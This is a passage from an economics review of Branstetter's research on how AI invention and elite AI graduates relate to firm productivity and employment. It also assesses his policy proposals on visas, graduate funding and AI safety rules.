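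The Chicago Fed's *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom* (2026) makes it less likely that the gains Branstetter found come from patenting alone. In its data, an AI patent worth about $270,000 is associated with 0.8 percent more employment, 1 percent more revenue and 0.3 percent higher total factor productivity after five years. The employment and revenue figures are roughly eight times those for software patents of the same value. The paper identifies AI patents by keywords in their titles, a much narrower definition than Branstetter's, and still reaches a similar result. Like his evidence, its evidence is correlational.

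### New jobs, or jobs taken from rivals?

Even if AI invention makes firms grow, the economy may gain fewer jobs than those firms do. The matched firms are in the same industry, so some may compete with each other. If firm A hires 69 people and firm B loses 69, A has 1,069 workers and B has 931. A is again 15 percent larger than B, as in the event study, but the two firms together employ the same number of people as before.

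The Chicago Fed economists looked for losses at rival firms by adding up the firms in each industry. They found no significant effect of AI patents on industry employment. The estimates were about as large as those for individual firms but far too imprecise to show or rule out such losses.

For productivity, there is more direct evidence that some of the gains from AI seem to come at other firms' expense. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, studied 2,600 innovative listed companies from 2011 to 2021. They attribute to AI an 8.87 percent rise in TFP among adopters, close to Branstetter's figure for inventors, and a 0.7 percent fall among the other firms. Across both groups, TFP still rose by 0.61 percent. Inui, Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Evidence on Firm Productivity, Organizational Restructuring, and Reallocation in Japan*, found that Japanese industries developing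 more AI shifted more activity toward their more productive firms. Total employment at firms developing AI did not fall significantly, but the share of highly skilled workers rose. Branstetter did not find this kind of change among American production workers.

Hampole and colleagues found that demand for labor fell between 2010 and 2023 in tasks that AI could do. But firms adopting AI became more productive and needed more workers for other tasks, so the effect on total employment was modest. Carollo and colleagues likewise judge that effects on the U.S. labor market so far look small and mixed, with some signs of harm to people early in their careers. Branstetter's employment result is compatible with both findings, but it describes the firms most likely to be growing.

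### AI users and newer systems

Firms that use AI have struggled more at first than firms that invent it. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Productivity first fell at firms using AI, and they shed workers. Early adopters that got through the dip later grew faster on average. The AI-inventing firms Branstetter studied show no such dip after their first patent, possibly because they had made the costly adjustments before applying for it.

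Evidence from hiring had shown no reliable productivity gain, but it has moved closer to Branstetter's findings. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) report early productivity gains, which they trace to "organization capital", meaning lasting knowledge built into a firm's systems, data and workflows. The University of Maryland's summary of the research, *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, puts the gain at roughly one percentage point of extra productivity growth a year from 2018 to 2024 for a firm whose AI investment rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between firms.

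Those gains begin just as Branstetter's Census estimates end. Either inventors benefited years before other firms investing in AI, as the electricity comparison would suggest, or the two methods measure different things. Babina (2026) cautions in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that data on invention and data on use can lead to different conclusions. For example, finance was one of the two sectors without a gain in Branstetter's 2020 comparison, but when Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, they found some of the largest productivity gains in finance.

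The findings on jobs and pay stop in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The Census results Branstetter presented in June 2026 match those of the 2024 draft, and Baviskar and colleagues list an updated Census analysis as future work. The findings mostly concern older kinds of AI, such as image analysis and prediction, and can't show how firms change their staffing when software can write reports or code. The Compustat data reach 2024, but a firm that first applied for an AI patent in 2023 has only one year of later results, which isn't enough to judge an effect that may take five years.

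Newer AI systems may also weaken the link between patents and productivity. Branstetter told the Tokyo audience that a single employee can now devise a valuable use for a language model without producing a patent or a paper. Nagaoka (2026), in *Comments on "Quantifying the impact of AI invention on productivity"*, adds that better general-purpose models may make some of their customers' research and patenting unnecessary. A firm could then gain a great deal from AI without obtaining more AI patents.

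## What policies does he recommend?

Branstetter's most definite recommendations are about the supply of AI experts. He wants the United States to admit many more of them, support graduate education in AI and keep funding basic research. He has said much less about how to help workers who lose their jobs to the technology.

### Displaced workers and training

In slides from 2020, Alderucci and colleagues said the good news was that "we have some time to get ahead of any AI-driven disruption". Governments could use that time to prepare policies to cushion displaced workers. The bad news was that economists lacked basic data on how firms were developing and using AI, a problem Branstetter went on to work on. Neither the slides nor his later AI papers and briefs include a particular policy.

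Brynjolfsson and his coauthors found in their payroll study that employment had already fallen, relative to other workers, among the youngest people in the occupations most exposed to AI. According to RIETI's summary of the June 2026 talk, Branstetter said that AI was beginning to automate much high-level cognitive work, while machines still did poorly at physical tasks in unpredictable surroundings. If so, analysts and programmers may need help along with factory workers.

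The Future of Work Initiative's best-developed proposal for displaced workers comes from Branstetter's faculty colleague Brian Kovak, whom Carnegie Mellon University credits with research on wage insurance. Wage insurance temporarily tops up the pay of people who lose a job and accept a new one at a lower wage. If a worker moved from a $60,000 job to a $45,000 one, a program that covered half the difference would add $7,500 a year until the benefit ended. Wage insurance starts when a person returns to work, which is when unemployment benefits generally stop, so it rewards people for taking a job sooner.

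*Wage Insurance* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, describes a U.S. program for workers displaced by international trade. Eligible workers were more likely to have a job in the first two years after losing theirs, and they earned more in the long run. The program might work less well for people harmed by AI, because it would do nothing for graduates who can't find a first job, and the payroll evidence of harm is strongest among the young.

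In his AI papers and briefs, Branstetter makes proposals for graduate study but not for schools or retraining. He has spoken publicly about jobs and education, in two talks that the Block Center lists by title, "Does Technology Kill Jobs?" and "Can AI Make Education Great Again?" In their 2017 forecast, he and Sichel expected online learning to raise productivity.

His findings on employment also don't show that displacement will be mild. Carnegie Mellon University reports that *The Economist* cited his work with Alderucci as showing 25 percent faster employment growth at firms that "used even basic AI". But the study identified firms by their AI patents, so it describes firms that invent AI. Their customers might use the technology to cut staff, and the study would not count those job losses.

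### The pyramid of AI skills

Branstetter's case for more experts starts with the skills he says a firm needs to use advanced AI, which he and Hovy describe as a "pyramid" in their 2024 white paper. At the bottom are self-taught programmers who use standard AI tools. In the middle are people with bachelor's or master's degrees that included specialized AI training, not necessarily from elite universities. At the top are a few "software architects" trained by leading academic scientists. Firms may need these architects to out-engineer their rivals, though not necessarily to apply existing tools.

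Baviskar and colleagues give three reasons elite graduates might matter. Much frontier knowledge is not yet in textbooks, so a firm's employees learn it by working beside someone who has it. Elite graduates can also improve how a firm runs experiments and evaluates its systems. And they stay in touch with other researchers, so their employers may hear of breakthroughs early.

Branstetter and Hovy illustrate the idea with an invented Carnegie Mellon graduate who joins Google DeepMind and learns to apply AI to medical images. The graduate takes that skill to Siemens Healthineers, a medical equipment company, and then to a diagnostic imaging start-up. If elite training matters, each employer should do better than similar firms without such a graduate.

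Tracking people also reveals invention that is not patented. In Tokyo, Branstetter gave the example of quantitative hedge funds, which hire many computer science Ph.D.s at salaries of several hundred thousand dollars but produce no patents. The salaries suggest the funds expect a large return.

### Tracing the students

To find the leading scientists, the team divided AI into ten subfields, such as robotics and computer vision, and collected publications from their main journals and conferences. They then ranked authors by h-index. A scientist has an h-index of 40 if 40 of their papers have each received at least 40 citations. Citation habits differ across subfields, so the team adjusted the scores for each one and took roughly its top 0.2 percent. The team calls the resulting group of about 2,000 people the "immortals".

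The next step was to identify their doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers from university websites, CVs and a dissertation database. By June 2026, Baviskar and colleagues had found more than 32,000, about 22,000 of them in the United States. The team traced their jobs mainly through Revelio Labs, which organizes data from LinkedIn profiles, and matched the employers to listed companies in Compustat.

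The method favors some researchers over others. At the 2024 workshop, as Orrell recounts, Diane Coyle warned that relying on publication data from Elsevier, a scientific publisher, might introduce biases. The economist Julia Lane questioned whether new AI Ph.D.s are a good measure of investment in AI, since their contribution to innovation is uncertain, and suggested following the experts who attend conferences. The h-index tends to rise over a career, so the ranking may miss young scientists behind recent advances. About half of the immortals come from two categories, information retrieval and general AI. In October 2025 the team had not finished identifying the immortals' students.

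Baviskar and colleagues sorted the careers of 5,763 graduates into five groups. That is about a quarter of those based in the United States.

| Main sector | People | Began there | In latest record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 1,558 | 85.9% | 82.8% |
| Information | 1,491 | 64.9% | 78.6% |
| Professional services | 1,259 | 36.1% | 41.1% |
| Big Tech | 863 | 81.7% | 81.9% |
| Manufacturing | 592 | 57.3% | 55.3% |

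The researchers conclude that the largest technology companies have not absorbed a disproportionate share of elite graduates. But those companies employed 20.9 percent of the elite graduates working in industry in 2023, up from about 10 percent in 2010 and far above their share of all American jobs. The graduates who start in Big Tech are also the youngest group, and most of them stay. Other employers may therefore find it harder to recruit elite graduates than the graduates' overall distribution across employers suggests.

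### Do the experts make firms more productive?

Baviskar and colleagues estimated how much elite graduates raise a firm's productivity using the same equation as in their Compustat study of patents, but replaced the stock of AI patents with the number of elite graduates the firm had hired. In their October 2025 paper, they estimated a TFP gain of 8 to 13 percent. In the June 2026 slides, they gave 7 to 13 percent for TFP and 7 to 12 percent for labor productivity. For a company with $1 billion of value added, the TFP range in the slides would mean another $70 million to $130 million of value added a year from the same workers and capital.

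An earlier test produced a less favorable result. Alderucci and colleagues counted papers that leading scientists had co-written with company researchers, and linked them to Census records. Disclosure rules allowed them to publish only the direction and statistical significance of each relationship.

| Comparison | Pay per employee | AI patents | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in the same industry and year | Higher | More | Higher |
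| Each firm with itself over time | Higher | More | No significant link |
| Only firms with joint papers | Higher | More | No significant link |

Firms that published with leading scientists had higher revenue per employee than others in their industry, but a firm's revenue per employee did not reliably rise as it published more joint papers. This may be because productive firms attract top scientists. The data could also be too limited to show an effect, since a small group of firms accounted for most of the joint papers. And writing a paper with an outside scientist may change a company less than hiring one of the scientist's students.

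The hiring estimates do better on this test, since the gain remains when each firm is compared with itself. But they could still reflect reverse causation. Companies that hire elite graduates are larger, older, more profitable and more productive than other listed companies. As with the patent estimates, comparing a firm with itself doesn't remove temporary advantages, such as a surge in sales that pays for expensive researchers. The team also used hiring from one and two years earlier to predict productivity, but that helps less if a company's good years tend to come in a row.

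Baviskar and colleagues acknowledge that these regressions can't rule out such problems. The causal effect in their abstract comes from an event study of firms' first AI patents, not their first elite hires. Nagaoka's objection to the patent estimates also applies here. Firms that invest in AI usually invest in other research at the same time, so the estimated effect of AI graduates may include the work of chemists or engineers hired alongside them. RIETI's summary calls the talent results preliminary, which seems right.

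Even if AI specialists raise productivity, the gain may not depend on the top few. Babina and colleagues, who study AI workers at every level, trace the productivity gains they find to AI-skilled jobs that build lasting knowledge within a firm. If people with ordinary master's degrees can do most of that work, training more of them would help more firms than competing for the students of 2,000 scientists. Testing this would require comparing elite AI hires with others at the same firms.

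### More visas for AI experts

Branstetter and Hovy say their project supports a "large and immediate increase" in H-1B visas, green cards, or both for foreign graduates of top American doctoral programs in AI and similarly skilled graduates of foreign programs. An H-1B is a temporary visa for employer-sponsored skilled workers, and a green card gives permanent residence. In an undated policy brief, Branstetter more narrowly recommends "meaningful steps" to let more foreign graduates of American AI programs work in the country. The version of the white paper in Orrell's 2025 volume repeats the claim of a global shortage but leaves out the visa proposal.

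The Immigration and Nationality Act caps new H-1B visas at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities. Universities and nonprofit research institutes are exempt from the cap. In September 2025 a presidential proclamation required, for an initial 12 months, a $100,000 payment with many new petitions for workers outside the country. This moved policy away from what Branstetter wants and mainly affected his second group, the graduates of foreign programs.

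Critics of the H-1B program say that companies use it to replace Americans with cheaper foreign workers. But if, as in the pyramid, architects are scarce and firms can't start ambitious projects without them, each one admitted creates work for the programmers and engineers lower down. Employment growth at AI-inventing firms is consistent with this, though immigrants may not have caused it. Some workers at the same firms may also lose out. Baviskar and colleagues note that production workers make up a smaller share of employees at manufacturers with elite AI graduates than at other manufacturers, which they see as consistent with automation. Because this compares different firms, the gap may have existed before the graduates arrived.

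The reply also works only if the additional visas go to architects. The H-1B covers many skilled occupations, so a general increase would mostly admit other workers. The number of possible elite recruits is limited too. About 10,000 of the 32,000 students traced so far are based outside the United States, and many may not want to move. Reserving visas for people with AI doctorates would fit Branstetter's argument better than raising the overall cap. Green cards would fit it better still, because he expects experts to spread knowledge by moving between firms, and green card holders can change jobs without a new employer filing a petition.

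The evidence for a shortage of elite graduates is weaker than the evidence that they are useful. Even if firms gain from hiring them, we don't know how many more firms would hire them if they could. Better evidence would be unfilled jobs, or pay rising faster than for similar researchers in other fields. Branstetter and Hovy rely on preliminary evidence and the views of industry insiders. Researchers could run a better test when the government allocates H-1B visas by lottery, by comparing firms that win with firms that lose, because chance helps decide which firms get the workers they asked for.

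The shortage may also ease as the technology matures. In Tokyo, Branstetter cited "We have no moat", a leaked memo attributed to Google, as evidence that the ideas behind large language models are now widely understood. He also said that many computer scientists expect researchers to leave the big AI companies for ventures focused on particular industries. That would spread expertise to more firms without any change in visa policy. But if he is right about how much specialists contribute, the new companies will want to hire them too.

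### Graduate education and public research

In the brief, Branstetter asks the federal government to support graduate education in AI-related subjects as well as basic research. Training more experts at home is slower than admitting them from abroad, since a doctorate takes years. The main limit may be the number of teachers. By the team's count, leading scientists have each trained about 16 of the students identified so far, over a whole career. Scholarships would attract more applicants but wouldn't create more places in those scientists' laboratories.

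Branstetter and Hovy justify public research funding by its economic results. They argue that government has limited money for science, and that a large long-term investment in AI research would be harder to defend if AI raised profits without raising productivity or employment. They see a strong case for the investment because firms that invent AI become more productive and hire more people.

But large gains to the inventing firms could equally suggest that companies will pay for the research themselves. Economists usually justify public funding by benefits a private funder can't capture, such as discoveries that competitors use for free. Branstetter's estimates cover only the inventing firms, so they don't include those benefits.

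His talent research suggests a better argument for public funding of university laboratories, which pays for both discoveries and the training of the people who will apply them. Alderucci and colleagues observe that technology companies do some frontier research but don't train students as universities do. A company that pays for a doctorate may lose the graduate to a competitor, so it has reason to spend too little on teaching.

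The history of AI patents suggests that both public and private research are valuable. According to RIETI's summary, AI patenting rose sharply twice, first after Geoffrey Hinton's advances in deep learning and again with the spread of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Hinton did much of that work at a university, while researchers at Google introduced the transformer. Branstetter noted in Tokyo that patents for particular uses of AI often cite academic papers, and said economists had underused these citations. Tracing them to publicly funded research would test his funding proposal more directly than measuring the productivity of patent owners does.

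### Safety rules and new companies

Branstetter's remaining recommendation is that rules to make AI safe should "not impede AI-related innovations". Some inventions are dangerous, however, and a rule that never impeded any of them would do little. Revenue and productivity figures also leave out harm to people outside the firm. The recommendation is more reasonable as a warning against rules whose drawbacks outweigh the harm they prevent, but the brief doesn't explain how to identify them. His research doesn't help identify them either, because it doesn't compare firms under different safety rules.

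Asked in Tokyo why Japan's patents and talent were not producing larger productivity gains, Branstetter said that the American organizations best at turning AI science into products tend to be young. IBM holds more AI patents than any other firm he has studied, yet has struggled to turn them into commercial products. By his account, OpenAI's founders included researchers who could not get enough support for their ideas at an established company. He argued that the United States has an advantage because people with untested ideas can raise money and recruit staff outside large organizations, which is harder in Japan.

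These examples were chosen after the fact, and many young companies with good scientists fail. His talent estimates can't yet be used to test the argument, because Compustat leaves out privately held AI start-ups. Baviskar and colleagues plan to match elite graduates to a broader set of firms that would include those start-ups.
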